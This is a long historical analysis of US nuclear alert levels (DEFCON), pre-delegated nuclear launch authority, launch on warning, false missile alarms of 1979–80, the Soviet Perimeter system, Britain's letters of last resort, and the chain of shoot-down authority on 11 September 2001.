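The first DEFCON alert came when the system was half a year old. Thomas Gates, the secretary of defence, was in Paris with President Eisenhower for a summit that was about to collapse over the American U-2 spy plane the Soviet Union had shot down. At about midnight on Sunday 15 May, Gates asked for a "quiet" increase in readiness, mainly to test communications. It was early evening in Washington, and the Joint Chiefs ordered DEFCON 3, apparently before the day ended there.

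Gates defended the decision at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Hearing Regarding Summit Conference of May, 1960 and Incidents Relating Thereto* (1960), but conceded that some commands had gone further than he anticipated. The public also noticed the alert. So many people in Denver picked up their telephones that they jammed the switchboards, according to the National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 472d NSC Meeting* (1960), and civil defence officials there announced that it was a test exercise. The alert probably had little effect on Moscow. Gates thought Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had already decided to wreck the conference.

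At that council meeting, seven months after the alert, Eisenhower asked what the term DEFCON meant. He also said that the May alert had really been a drill, and an aide replied that nobody had called it one. The officials present wanted DEFCONs to trigger civilian measures too. At DEFCON 1, for example, half of a selected emergency staff would move to a relocation site. Eisenhower accepted most of this but insisted that the president be consulted if at all feasible. He also asked for a draft broadcast of about 150 words, with some blanks. The civil defence director objected that conditions varied a great deal, but Eisenhower replied that the thermonuclear bomb did not vary very much.

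On 21 October 1962, before the public knew there was a crisis, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent a telegram ordering commands to go to DEFCON 3 worldwide when President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba. He announced it the following evening. In a memorandum, *Additional Decisions*, LeMay (1962), the head of the air force, recommended the same step. He wanted it to proceed without undue public notice while giving the communist powers a clear warning.

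SAC then went to DEFCON 2, the only time a major part of the American forces is known to have done so in a superpower crisis. By 24 October it had 1,436 bombers and 145 missiles ready, with 65 armed bombers in the air at any moment, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*. *SAC Orders Alert to DEFCON-2* (2015), on the history blog JFK+50, recounts that General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, broadcast an alert message on open radio channels so Soviet listeners could hear it. He apparently did this without asking Washington. The force stayed at DEFCON 2 until 21 November, more than three weeks after Khrushchev had agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba.

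The Soviet Union raised its own alert levels, though not as far. Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, think that fear of accidents and miscalculation pushed both leaders towards a settlement, and that the DEFCON status symbolised that risk. Kennedy was also blockading Cuba and preparing to invade it, so nobody can say how much the alert alone contributed to the settlement.

### October 1973 and August 1976

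Late in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Israeli troops surrounded an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire. At 9:35 p.m. on 24 October, the Soviet ambassador read Henry Kissinger a letter in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, threatened to act alone if the Americans would not help enforce the truce. Seven officials met at about 10:40 while President Nixon slept upstairs. About an hour later, at 11:41, Admiral Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, ordered DEFCON 3 worldwide, two hours and six minutes after the ambassador read the letter. These times come from *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, an official history by the U.S. Department of Defense.

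Kissinger wanted the Soviets to notice the alert without the American public finding out, and Moorer assured him this was possible. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defence, was amazed, since reservists all over the country would be phoned at home. Kissinger heard the details on the radio the next morning. Of the NATO allies, only Britain had known beforehand, and the others were furious. Reporters asked whether the administration had staged the alert to distract them from the Watergate scandal. Burr (2009) recounts that the controversy grew when it emerged that Nixon might have had no part in the decision.

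Meanwhile, commanders were working through their DEFCON 3 plans. In an underground launch centre in Montana, Bruce Blair and a fellow officer took their launch keys and code cards out of the safe and laid them on the console, mostly to save a little time later. At an air base in New Hampshire, a two-man bomber crew had to stay in each other's sight for hours under the rules for guarding secret papers. They had slept less than two hours in the past 36 and might have had to fly a heavily loaded aircraft to another base in bad weather. Blair, who later studied nuclear command at Princeton, told Smithsonian magazine that Kissinger "had no clue" which operations the order would start.

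The Soviets detected the alert immediately. Some of Brezhnev's colleagues wanted to mobilise in reply, but he refused and decided to ignore the alert until Nixon had calmed down. Kissinger thought the alert had succeeded, because no Soviet troops arrived, but Brezhnev's government had no serious plans to send them. The official history and Burr and Kimball both describe the Soviet threat as a bluff, and Burr and Kimball call the American response an overreaction. Their reading is more convincing than Kissinger's, but it depends on Soviet evidence that the American officials who ordered the alert did not have that night.

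The 1976 alert covered only Korea. On the morning of 18 August, North Korean soldiers killed two American officers supervising the trimming of a poplar in the demilitarised zone. American forces in Korea went to DEFCON 3 within about a day. On 21 August, engineers cut the tree down while bombers flew towards the border. The operation was over by eight in the morning. The North Koreans stood and watched, and one of their leaders later offered something close to an apology.

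Jerome Martin, an air force historian, told Smithsonian magazine that the alert did what people expect of one by readying the forces that might fight and showing that Washington was serious. It also supported a specific task. The situation was still dangerous, and soldiers near the tree expected to die if shooting started. Hayes (2018), in *The August 1976 Incident Revisited*, implies that the White House had not kept the authority to escalate to all-out war for itself, and adds that no president has since let so dangerous a situation develop under those conditions.

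### 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defence, and General Richard Myers, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs, raised American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3. The order appears to have gone out within minutes of the decision, a little before eleven in the morning, about an hour after an airliner hit the Pentagon. By then the last of the four hijacked aircraft had crashed.

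DEFCON 3 prepares forces for war with another state. It doesn't help find a hijacked airliner, and the orders about shooting one down went through other channels. According to Blair, the military knew that the level was a poor fit for the attack. But in the first uncertain hours, it was the quickest way to secure the perimeters of American bases around the world. Every command already had the plan in a binder, so one short message could put guards on all the gates.

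The same message put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert and shut the blast doors of the air-defence headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain. It also set off procedures for preserving the government in a Soviet nuclear attack. These restricted the movements of the president and vice-president, which helped to keep them out of sight on a day when the public wanted to see them.

Blair's explanation may be slightly too simple. The forces had a separate scale for terrorism, the force protection conditions, designed for guarding bases, and many bases went to its highest stage that day. Officials who don't yet know who is attacking also have some reason to prepare for war with a foreign state. Still, the case shows how officials can choose a prepared option because it is ready. Everyone making the decision can see the delay in devising something better, while the prepared option's drawbacks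 appear later and affect other people.

The attackers were dead, so the alert could hardly deter them. Russia was the country most likely to react, and its bombers were in the middle of an exercise. A telephone call to President Putin did more for safety than anything in the DEFCON 3 plans. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, later recalled telling him that American forces were going on alert. He answered that the Russians could see it and were standing their own forces down.

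### Alerts and loss of control

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied the alerts of 1960, 1962 and 1973 in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985) and concluded that leaders had less control over the alerts than they believed. A leader thinks of an alert as a signal, but the forces carry it out through thousands of separate procedures, which officers wrote years earlier for a war and which the leader has probably never read. Commanders may interpret a vague order broadly, as they did with Gates's request for a quiet increase. Their actions may also start a spiral in which each side responds to the other's precautions.

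Sagan argued that alerts become more dangerous when both sides hold large forces that can react quickly, and that leaders should learn what the alert procedures contain before they need them. He did not rule out ordering alerts. Forces left unready in a real crisis may tempt an enemy to strike first.

*The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes many more mishaps from October 1962. On the night of 25 October, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, fired at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin set off the signal to launch instead, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear rockets. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Two days later a U-2 strayed over Siberia, and the American fighters that took off to protect it were carrying nuclear missiles because of the alert.

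None of these mistakes started a war, and people who trust the system can point to the officer on the runway. But the alert had increased the number of armed aircraft and the opportunities for error. Keeping control also took up decision-makers' time. The National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) describes senior civilians working around the clock to keep military operations from accidentally setting off a clash.

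The argument for alerts is that they let leaders respond quickly without yet attacking. LeMay argued in 1962 that readiness would warn the other side and leave the president the most freedom in choosing his next move. In 1973, White House officials had to answer a threat overnight, and the obvious alternative to an alert was to send American troops to Egypt. An alert needed no new plan, and they could cancel it two days later.

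The evidence for that argument is stronger on speed than on whether alerts change an adversary's mind. In October 1969 Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces to make Moscow put pressure on North Vietnam. The Soviets gave no help, and Burr and Kimball suggest that the alert may have looked pointless because there was no crisis under way. The alerts of 1960 and 2001 had no clear effect on the adversary, and in 1973 there was no invasion to prevent. The alert in Korea in 1976 was the most successful on the list, but the North Koreans also faced infantry, men with chainsaws and many bombers overhead.

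The 1976 Korean alert also suggests a partial remedy, which is to make the bundles smaller. That alert covered one region and served one operation. Blair points out that a president who has second thoughts about a worldwide DEFCON can only cancel it, not adjust it. A smaller bundle would also have helped in 2001, if somebody had prepared one that protected the bases without involving the missile crews. But each extra bundle is another option for officials to understand and compare in a crisis, and in 1973 they took an hour to choose one whose contents Kissinger did not know.

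## Advance authority to use nuclear weapons

At every DEFCON level, permission to use nuclear weapons had to come from the president, and Soviet bombers would probably attack Washington early in a war. President Eisenhower therefore had to plan for an attack that killed him or cut his communications before he could give an order. A successor would take over by law, but the attack might destroy weapons on the ground while commanders were finding out who was still alive.

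Eisenhower's answer was pre-delegation. He started with air defence, where there was the least time to ask and the weapons seemed least dangerous.

### Nuclear weapons against bombers

The anti-aircraft weapons of the early 1950s often missed fast, high-flying bombers, but a nuclear warhead could miss by a wide margin and still destroy its target. In February 1955 a panel led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended making such warheads the main armament of American air defence. It also wanted the forces to have "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads", so that they could hit bombers while the bombers were still far from their targets. The panel expected little harm on the ground. According to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), it calculated that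 all the air-defence warheads together would have about the explosive power of one strategic bomb.

Eisenhower approved the advance authority in April 1956, eight months before the first weapon it covered, the Genie rocket, entered service. In July 1957 five air force officers volunteered to stand in the Nevada desert while a Genie exploded 18,000 feet above them, which helped the air force publicise the weapon.

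The authority itself was meant to be secret, but that September General Earle Partridge, who commanded the air defences, told a magazine that the president had already approved the use of any weapon against a hostile aircraft. He added that his officers "probably would be on the phone talking to people when the thing went off." The public hardly reacted. By 1961 air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal.

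### Eisenhower's instructions

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader authorisation. It covered attacks from the sea and attacks on American forces abroad, and it allowed retaliation after a nuclear attack on the United States. It could not take effect until the Defense Department had written instructions for commanders and both the State Department and the president had accepted them. Eisenhower approved a version in early 1959 and instructions for individual commanders later that year. Revisions continued until May 1960.

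The wording caused much of the trouble. In September 1958 James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, pointed out several gaps in a draft (*Memorandum From Lay to Gray*). The draft defined an attack as a major assault that posed an immediate and vital threat to the United States or its main forces, yet one of its examples was a single submarine trying to enter a large American port underwater. It also let commanders assume that an unidentified attacker belonged to the Soviet Union or its allies. Lay asked about an attack by a Middle Eastern country, a practical question because American marines had landed in Lebanon that July. The draft also let commanders defend themselves against all parts of an attacking force, including those on Soviet territory. Lay noted that, with long-range weapons, such a defence might amount to retaliation.

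Eisenhower raised similar problems that December, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, a set of White House minutes. He asked whether a commander would decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect his other ships if an enemy submarine fired two torpedoes at an aircraft carrier. He mentioned the Panay, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937 without starting a war. He did not want a commander to turn an incident like that into a major conflict.

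Eisenhower's officials had by then narrowed the draft. Commanders could pursue attackers into other countries, but into the Soviet Union only if the United States itself had come under attack. Eisenhower still did not sign the letter that day and kept it to study.

The final instructions gave authority to a small group of senior officers, including the heads of Strategic Air Command (SAC) and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Eisenhower had said in June 1958 that giving it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", as Burr (2001) recounts. He did not want the senior officers to pass the authority down to subordinates without his specific approval.

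The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* allowed a commander to act on this authority only when there was clearly no time to get a decision from the president or a successor. He had to make sure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation", and it lapsed as soon as he could reach the president again. When striking from a friendly country, he had to respect any agreement with its government.

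The Atlantic commander received more detail about what to do if he lost contact with Washington. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required him to identify every possible means of communication beforehand and use them to find out whether an attack had occurred. He could assume there had been an attack only after establishing that communication was impossible. If he then sent bombers, he had to warn the crews that he might recall them.

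Losing contact with Washington is weak evidence that it has been attacked, because a serious equipment failure could also cut communications. In November 1961, SAC headquarters lost its lines to NORAD and to its early-warning radars at the same moment, and bomber crews started their engines. The cause was an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado. The crew of a bomber flying near the radar in Greenland confirmed that it was still there.

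The instructions also allowed first use of nuclear weapons. Burr points out that, for forces abroad, they mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. If Soviet tanks had overwhelmed the American army in West Germany, its commander could have responded with nuclear weapons. This fitted NATO's plans at the time, although Eisenhower had reservations.

Eisenhower tried to reduce the remaining risk by limiting who read the instructions and making sure they understood them the same way. In November 1959 he asked to approve any further guidance himself, and told Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defence, to meet the commanders so that they would be of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the instructions. He had earlier expected only six or seven commanders to read them, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

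### Bundy's four cases

President Kennedy left the instructions in force, and President Johnson approved a simplified version in March 1964. The instructions nearly became public that September, when Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, talked about delegated nuclear authority. Johnson replied in a speech that he alone controlled the weapons. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, believed this was inaccurate and suggested admitting that instructions existed for some very specialised contingencies. Johnson never corrected the record, according to the National Security Archive.

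On 23 September, *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* gave Johnson a summary of the instructions, which covered four emergencies.

| Emergency | What commanders could attack | Duty to contact the president |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States through air or space | Military targets in the air | None, if the delay would make it impossible to prevent the attack |
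| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | Military targets in the air or at sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to prevent the attack |
| Nuclear attack on the United States, already carried out | The Soviet Union | Every effort |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | Every effort consistent with preserving the command |

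Bundy attributed the extra latitude to use nuclear weapons in the air and at sea to Eisenhower's view that the decision was much less serious when a weapon would hit only military forces. A mistaken nuclear shot over northern Canada would be terrible, but it would not destroy a city like Leningrad.

Timing supported the same distinction. A commander who waits twenty minutes before firing at a bomber has probably lost the chance to stop it. Retaliation can still be carried out after a twenty-minute delay, as long as the weapons and someone who can order their use survive. Waiting was therefore more dangerous in the two defensive cases, and a false alarm was less dangerous.

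The distinction is less reassuring in a crisis, because a nuclear explosion over the sea could start the larger war that the limits were supposed to prevent. During the Cuban missile crisis, senior defence officials wanted to respond to any bomber raid with conventional weapons only. According to the National Security Archive, they did not realise how completely the air-defence plans depended on nuclear weapons. Commanders still had the authority to use them, which the previous administration had delegated six years earlier.

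### Furtherance

The instructions that Johnson approved in 1964 were code-named Furtherance. On 14 October 1968, during discussions about Vietnam, Secretary of Defence Clark Clifford asked him to change them.

The National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) record Clifford's explanation that the advance orders applied if the president had been killed or could not be found. They called for a full nuclear response to an attack, against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which country had attacked or whether the attack was deliberate. "There could be a small-scale or accidental attack", Clifford warned. The plan also required a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

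Clifford's first change let commanders limit their response and direct it against one country rather than both. Under the second, they would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The third divided the instructions into two documents. Burr (2012) explains in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* that the second document summarized American nuclear agreements with other countries.

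Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, called the change essential and added, "This was dangerous." The chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended approval, and three other officers concurred. Johnson authorised the new instructions the next day, and the commanders received their briefings on 4 November.

The old orders are hard to reconcile with Bundy's summary. He had not mentioned China and had written that an attack on forces abroad did not permit a strike on the Soviet Union. The national nuclear war plan, known as the SIOP, may explain the discrepancy. Its first version, in 1960, called for bombers and missiles to attack the whole communist bloc. General David Shoup, the head of the marines, complained that it was "unfair" to attack China if it had done nothing. A later version let the president withhold the attack on a particular country, but Burr thinks the Furtherance instructions contained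 no explicit order to spare China. A commander with authority to retaliate against the Soviet Union may have had only one plan ready, which included both countries.

If so, Furtherance combined pre-delegation with a single prepared option. The commander could judge whether the conditions had been met but had almost no choice about what to do next.

By 1968 the assumptions behind the old orders were badly out of date. Eisenhower's officials had written about a "Sino-Soviet bloc", but the Chinese and Soviet governments had been denouncing each other in public for years, and their soldiers fought on the border in March 1969. NATO had abandoned its own near-automatic nuclear response in 1967. Robert McNamara, Clifford's predecessor, had spent seven years asking for more flexible nuclear plans.

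Secrecy helps explain why the orders lasted so long. Even people who wrote top-secret studies of weaknesses in nuclear command could not discuss pre-delegation, so many of those best able to find the fault had no chance to point it out. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because McNamara reviewed the orders in 1964 and recommended them, and officials at the White House, State Department and Pentagon exchanged papers about them from 1965 to 1967. Johnson had approved them on the understanding that they were basically Eisenhower's.

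The old instructions had no expiry date, so they stayed in force without anyone having to defend them until someone objected. A president who relied on Bundy's short summary would not have known there was anything to object to. When the objection finally reached Johnson, nobody in the room disagreed with it. Secret plans probably need compulsory reviews more than public ones do, and the reviewers need to work through an example with the real target list, because a summary may leave out important details.

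The government's published version, the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* (1968), omits the three paragraphs in which Clifford described the changes. The National Security Archive obtained the full text in 2012, nine years after asking for it.

### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and they must never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). The two requirements conflict because making a weapon quicker to use usually also makes it easier to use by mistake.

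In December 1958, General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Eisenhower that spreading nuclear weapons among more bases reduced control over them, but that commanders without weapons nearby might not get them in time. Civilians had originally kept custody of the weapons to prevent unauthorized use. In another *Memorandum of Conference with the President* from 1958, Eisenhower recalled the fear that "some military man, acting without civil restraint" might start a war.

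Pre-delegation helps ensure that nuclear weapons can always be used when needed, since the country can still launch them if the president is killed. It also makes it harder to ensure that they are never used when they shouldn't be, because more people can give the order, and they may have less information than the president would. Physical safeguards can reduce this risk, but they may also prevent commanders from using their advance authority. From 1962 the United States fitted many of its weapons in Europe with locks that needed a code. A general with advance authority cannot act on it without the code, but giving out the code beforehand removes much of the protection the lock provides.

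### Launch on warning

Another approach is launch on warning, in which a country fires its own missiles after its sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead arrives. The president keeps the authority to launch but has only a few minutes to decide.

A missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States. In the early 1960s radar gave about 15 minutes' warning, and satellites later raised this to between 25 and 30, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Missiles from submarines near the coast allowed much less warning. Once the president gave the order, American Minuteman missiles needed about seven minutes to reach a high altitude. Officers also had to check the warning and find the president. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later became secretary of defence, estimated that the president had three to seven minutes left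 to decide.

Harold Brown, a former air force secretary, argued in 1970 that the possibility of a launch on warning would make an attack on the missile fields risky and unattractive. As President Carter's secretary of defence, he supported adding a version of this option to the war plan. National Security Archive (2019) also describes the opposition. Planners had noted around 1960 that missiles, unlike bombers, could not turn back. A critic in the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide within minutes, but thought that policy should not require it. Colonel William Odom, on Carter's national security staff, added that the warning systems weren't good enough and that the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos.

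McNamara wanted to avoid having to launch missiles on warning of an attack. A witness recalled him saying that the United States would never do so while he was in office, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles so that enough would survive if it waited.

The United States kept the option of launching its missiles on warning of an attack. President Reagan's policy in 1981 was to keep Soviet planners unsure about what the United States would do, without relying irrevocably on launch on warning. George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticised the missiles' high alert status, but neither changed it as president.

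### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel Odom and mistakenly reported a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

On 9 November, software that simulated a Soviet attack reached the live warning screens at NORAD and several other command centres. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. The alarm lasted about six minutes, until satellite data failed to confirm an attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015). Brezhnev wrote to Carter that "there should be no errors in such matters."

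The next alarm came in March 1980, when the Soviet Union launched several real missiles from the Kurile Islands. Such launches were not unusual, but the area one of the missiles might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that officers convened an emergency conference call to assess the threat.

On 3 June, a NORAD computer began putting twos in place of zeros in routine messages about the number of missiles detected. Screens at SAC showed two missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD ran the computer for another three days to find the fault, and on the afternoon of 6 June the error recurred. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, though Brown told a surprised Carter that engineers could not make it fail again in tests.

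In the best-known story from these months, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 2,200 incoming missiles. Brzezinski was about to telephone the president when the aide called back to say that other systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive placed this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date seems more likely because a White House memorandum, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (National Security Archive, 1980), puts the June alarm in the early morning.

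Officers ended the computer alarms by checking the sensors directly. After 3 June the command centres kept a secure voice line open so that they could tell each other to ignore false computer messages. Brown warned Carter to expect more false alarms but promised that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action.

Scott Sagan, who had studied the nuclear alerts, was less confident. The officers might have reacted more strongly if relations with Moscow had been worse or if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time. A rough calculation supports this concern. Suppose a real surprise attack comes once in a thousand years and a serious false alarm twice a year. When an alarm sounds, the odds are 2,000 to 1 that it is false. If a second, independent sensor that wrongly confirms only one false alarm in a thousand then confirms this one, the odds are still 2 to 1 that there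 is no attack.

In a severe crisis, officers might reasonably think an attack is a hundred times as likely as usual. The same two sensor readings would then make the odds 50 to 1 that the attack was real. The people checking the sensors would have much more reason to believe them, even though the sensors would be no more accurate.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles that took off 40 minutes apart. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) revealed that this apparently ordinary test had rehearsed retaliation after an American strike had killed the Soviet leadership. The first missile carried a radio transmitter that sent the launch order to the second.

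The system, called Perimeter, was normally semi-dormant. The National Interest's *Dead Hand*, quoting the magazine Wired, describes how a senior official would switch it on in a crisis. It would then monitor for signs such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. If it detected them, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch the command rockets, which would broadcast orders to the missiles in their silos.

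Blair originally wrote that Perimeter would launch the warheads automatically. The National Security Archive later called it semi-automatic because of the officers in the bunker. By that description, it was a form of pre-delegation with an automatic check on the conditions, although nobody knows how freely the officers would have exercised their judgement. Blair was uneasy that so few people controlled the launch orders and that the system relied so heavily on automation.

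Two people who knew Perimeter told Wired that it was meant to encourage restraint. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even after his death has less reason to fire at the first warning. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, a blog post about the interviews, quotes one of the two people as saying that the system was supposed "to cool down all these hotheads". The reasoning is sound, but it comes from insiders with some reason to defend Perimeter, and no Soviet leader is known to have waited because of it.

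The Soviet government kept the system secret. A system meant to restrain Soviet leaders would work even if only they knew about it. Secrecy does seem to defeat the purpose of a deterrent, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from a line in the film *Dr. Strangelove* about that mistake.

### Britain's letters of last resort

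A new British prime minister writes the same letter by hand to the commanders of the country's four ballistic missile submarines, at least one of which is always on patrol. The letter contains instructions in case an attack destroys the British government. Each copy stays in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

The prime minister also names a deputy who can decide if the prime minister is dead. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that neither of them can give an order. The historian Peter Hennessy reported that the checks include listening for BBC Radio 4. The known options are to retaliate, hold fire, use the commander's own judgement, or place the submarine under an ally's command.

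Like Eisenhower's Atlantic commander, the captain has to draw conclusions from silence. But the submarine is hard to find, so the captain can spend hours or days making sure, which avoids much of the time pressure behind launch on warning. British submarines also do not need a code from London to fire. This helps ensure that the weapons can "always" be used when ordered, but somewhat weakens the assurance that they will "never" be used without authority, although several members of the crew have to take part.

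The public knows that the letters exist but not what is in them, so an enemy cannot be sure whether Britain would retaliate. Former prime minister James Callaghan said he would have retaliated if he had thought it necessary, but could never have forgiven himself afterwards. Denis Healey, who had been a deputy for this decision in the 1960s, said he would not have retaliated.

One clear advantage of the letters over Furtherance is that each lapses when the prime minister who wrote it leaves office, so every successor has to think about the question again. The letters could still go out of date during a long premiership, and because nobody else reads them, nobody can point out a badly worded instruction.

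### An untested authority

No American commander ever used the advance authority, but that is weak evidence that it was safe. Pre-delegation under the known instructions lasted about twelve and a half years, from April 1956 to October 1968. If the chance of a mistaken use had been 5% a year, the chance of getting through that period without one would still have been slightly better than even.

There is even less evidence about whether the authority would have worked. The emergency it was written for never came, so nobody knows whether commanders could have identified the attacker, tried every means of reaching the president, and kept the response within Eisenhower's limits. It is also unknown whether the authority helped deter an attack.

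The commanders' restraint during the Cuban missile crisis is some evidence that they could be trusted with advance authority, since they had armed aircraft in the air and many reasons to be nervous. But one of those commanders, General Power, had apparently made his open radio broadcast without asking Washington. Eisenhower had trusted his commanders not to exceed their instructions. Burr suggests that Eisenhower could tolerate the risk partly because he did not expect Soviet leaders to choose their own destruction.

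The history after 1968 is mostly secret. The available documents do not show whether President Nixon kept Johnson's version of Furtherance. In 1998 the White House declined to comment on whether any advance authority remained, but the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited other sources who said some elements did. Its present status in the United States is not public. It may survive in some form, or plans to keep a legal successor alive may have replaced it.

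## Delegated authority in air defence, naval combat and cyber operations

Unlike the commanders with nuclear authority, air defence and naval officers have had to decide within minutes whether to shoot at an aircraft, and some got it wrong. Investigators have reconstructed several of those decisions almost minute by minute. Cyber units received similar authority more recently, but most of what they have done with it is secret.

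### The shoot-down order of 11 September 2001

Before September 2001, the American military understood that only the president or the secretary of defence could order it to shoot down a commercial airliner. In an ordinary hijacking, according to the 9/11 Commission, an air traffic controller's report had to reach the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator. An official there would ask the Pentagon's command centre for an escort, which would ask the secretary's office. Fighters would then follow the airliner from five miles behind and watch it.

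On 11 September 2001, people lower down skipped most of these steps. At 8:38 a.m. controllers in Boston telephoned the north-eastern air-defence sector directly about American Airlines Flight 11. The sector's commander asked General Larry Arnold, who ran air defence for the continental United States, for permission to launch two fighters. Arnold replied, "Go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later." The fighters were still on the ground when Flight 11 hit the World Trade Center. Even so, the military had more warning of that crash than of the other three.

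Arnold could take that risk because he could call the fighters back. Permission to shoot took much longer. Vice-President Dick Cheney gave it from a shelter under the White House while President Bush was in the air.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:03 | A second airliner hits the World Trade Center |
| 9:37 | A third hits the Pentagon |
| 10:03 | United 93, the last hijacked airliner, crashes in Pennsylvania; White House officials are asking the president for authority to shoot |
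| 10:10 | Pilots over Washington hear that they do not have clearance to shoot |
| 10:10–10:15 | Cheney authorises fighters to engage an aircraft reported 80 miles away |
| 10:14–10:19 | A White House officer repeatedly relays the authorisation to the Pentagon |
| 10:18–10:20 | Cheney telephones Bush, who confirms it |
| 10:31 | Arnold's staff send it to the air-defence sectors by instant message |

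The shoot-down authorisation took 16 to 21 minutes to get from Cheney to the sector. It arrived 88 minutes after the second crash and 28 minutes after United 93 crashed. Officers at the sector did not pass it to the pilots circling Washington because they were unsure what it meant or how a pilot should carry it out. Those pilots had orders only to identify aircraft by type and tail number. Nobody had told them about the hijackings, and their leader suspected a Russian cruise missile. At 10:39 Cheney nevertheless told Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order and had already shot down a couple of aircraft.

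The 9/11 Commission estimated that United 93 would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if its passengers had not fought back. The air defenders first heard of the hijacking at 10:07, so they would have had 6 to 16 minutes to find the aircraft, get permission to shoot it down, relay that permission to the pilots and fire. Advance authority would have removed the need to get permission, but the air defenders still did not know where the aircraft was.

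The authority may already have existed. A declassified staff paper, the 9/11 Commission's *Memorandum for the Record*, notes that the peacetime rules let the commander of NORAD declare forces hostile and order his pilots to engage them. The definition of a hostile force covered civilians and terrorists who had committed a hostile act. The drafters had an attack from abroad in mind, but their wording does not seem to have excluded one from inside the country. This made no difference that day. The western sector asked at 10:11 which rules applied, and headquarters was still answering "peacetime" at 10:26. NORAD's commander did not have clear authority until 10:46, when the move to DEFCON 3 incidentally brought in looser rules.

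Another group of pilots, from the Air National Guard wing at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, had almost unlimited authority to shoot. Their commander, General David Wherley, had heard second-hand that the Secret Service wanted fighters. An agent on two telephones relayed instructions to him from the White House, and Wherley translated them as "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot. His pilots took off under that rule from 10:42. Bush and Cheney later said they had not known about these flights, and the Commission found no evidence that NORAD headquarters knew either.

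At about 10:30, people in the shelter heard that another hijacked aircraft was five to ten miles away, and Cheney again gave the order to shoot. The aircraft turned out to be a medical helicopter. If the order had reached a pilot in the right place, the helicopter might have been the only aircraft the military shot down that day.

### Authority for named commanders

Later that month, Bush approved new rules that named the officers who could give the order. The Independent's *USAF 'can shoot down hijacked planes'* reported that Arnold received the authority for 48 states and Lieutenant General Norton Schwartz for Alaska, as a "last resort". General Ralph Eberhart, NORAD's commander, said in *Generals Given Power to Order Downing of Jets* that officers would go "all the way to the president" if there was time, and that the regional commander could decide if there was not.

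Eberhart said in CBS News' *Preparing For The Unthinkable* that military crews also rehearsed a shoot-down at least twice a week and had to authenticate any order. General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a 9/11 Commission hearing in 2004 that the Pentagon had repaired its link to the FAA, which had taken 48 minutes to join the main conference call on the day of the attacks.

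By 2013, trained "engagement authorities" at regional air-defence centres decided whether to fire, according to *Noble Eagle Flies On* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013). Pilots described what they saw but were not allowed to fire without an order, except in self-defence. The rules therefore moved the decision to a level between the president and the pilots, to whom Wherley had given it.

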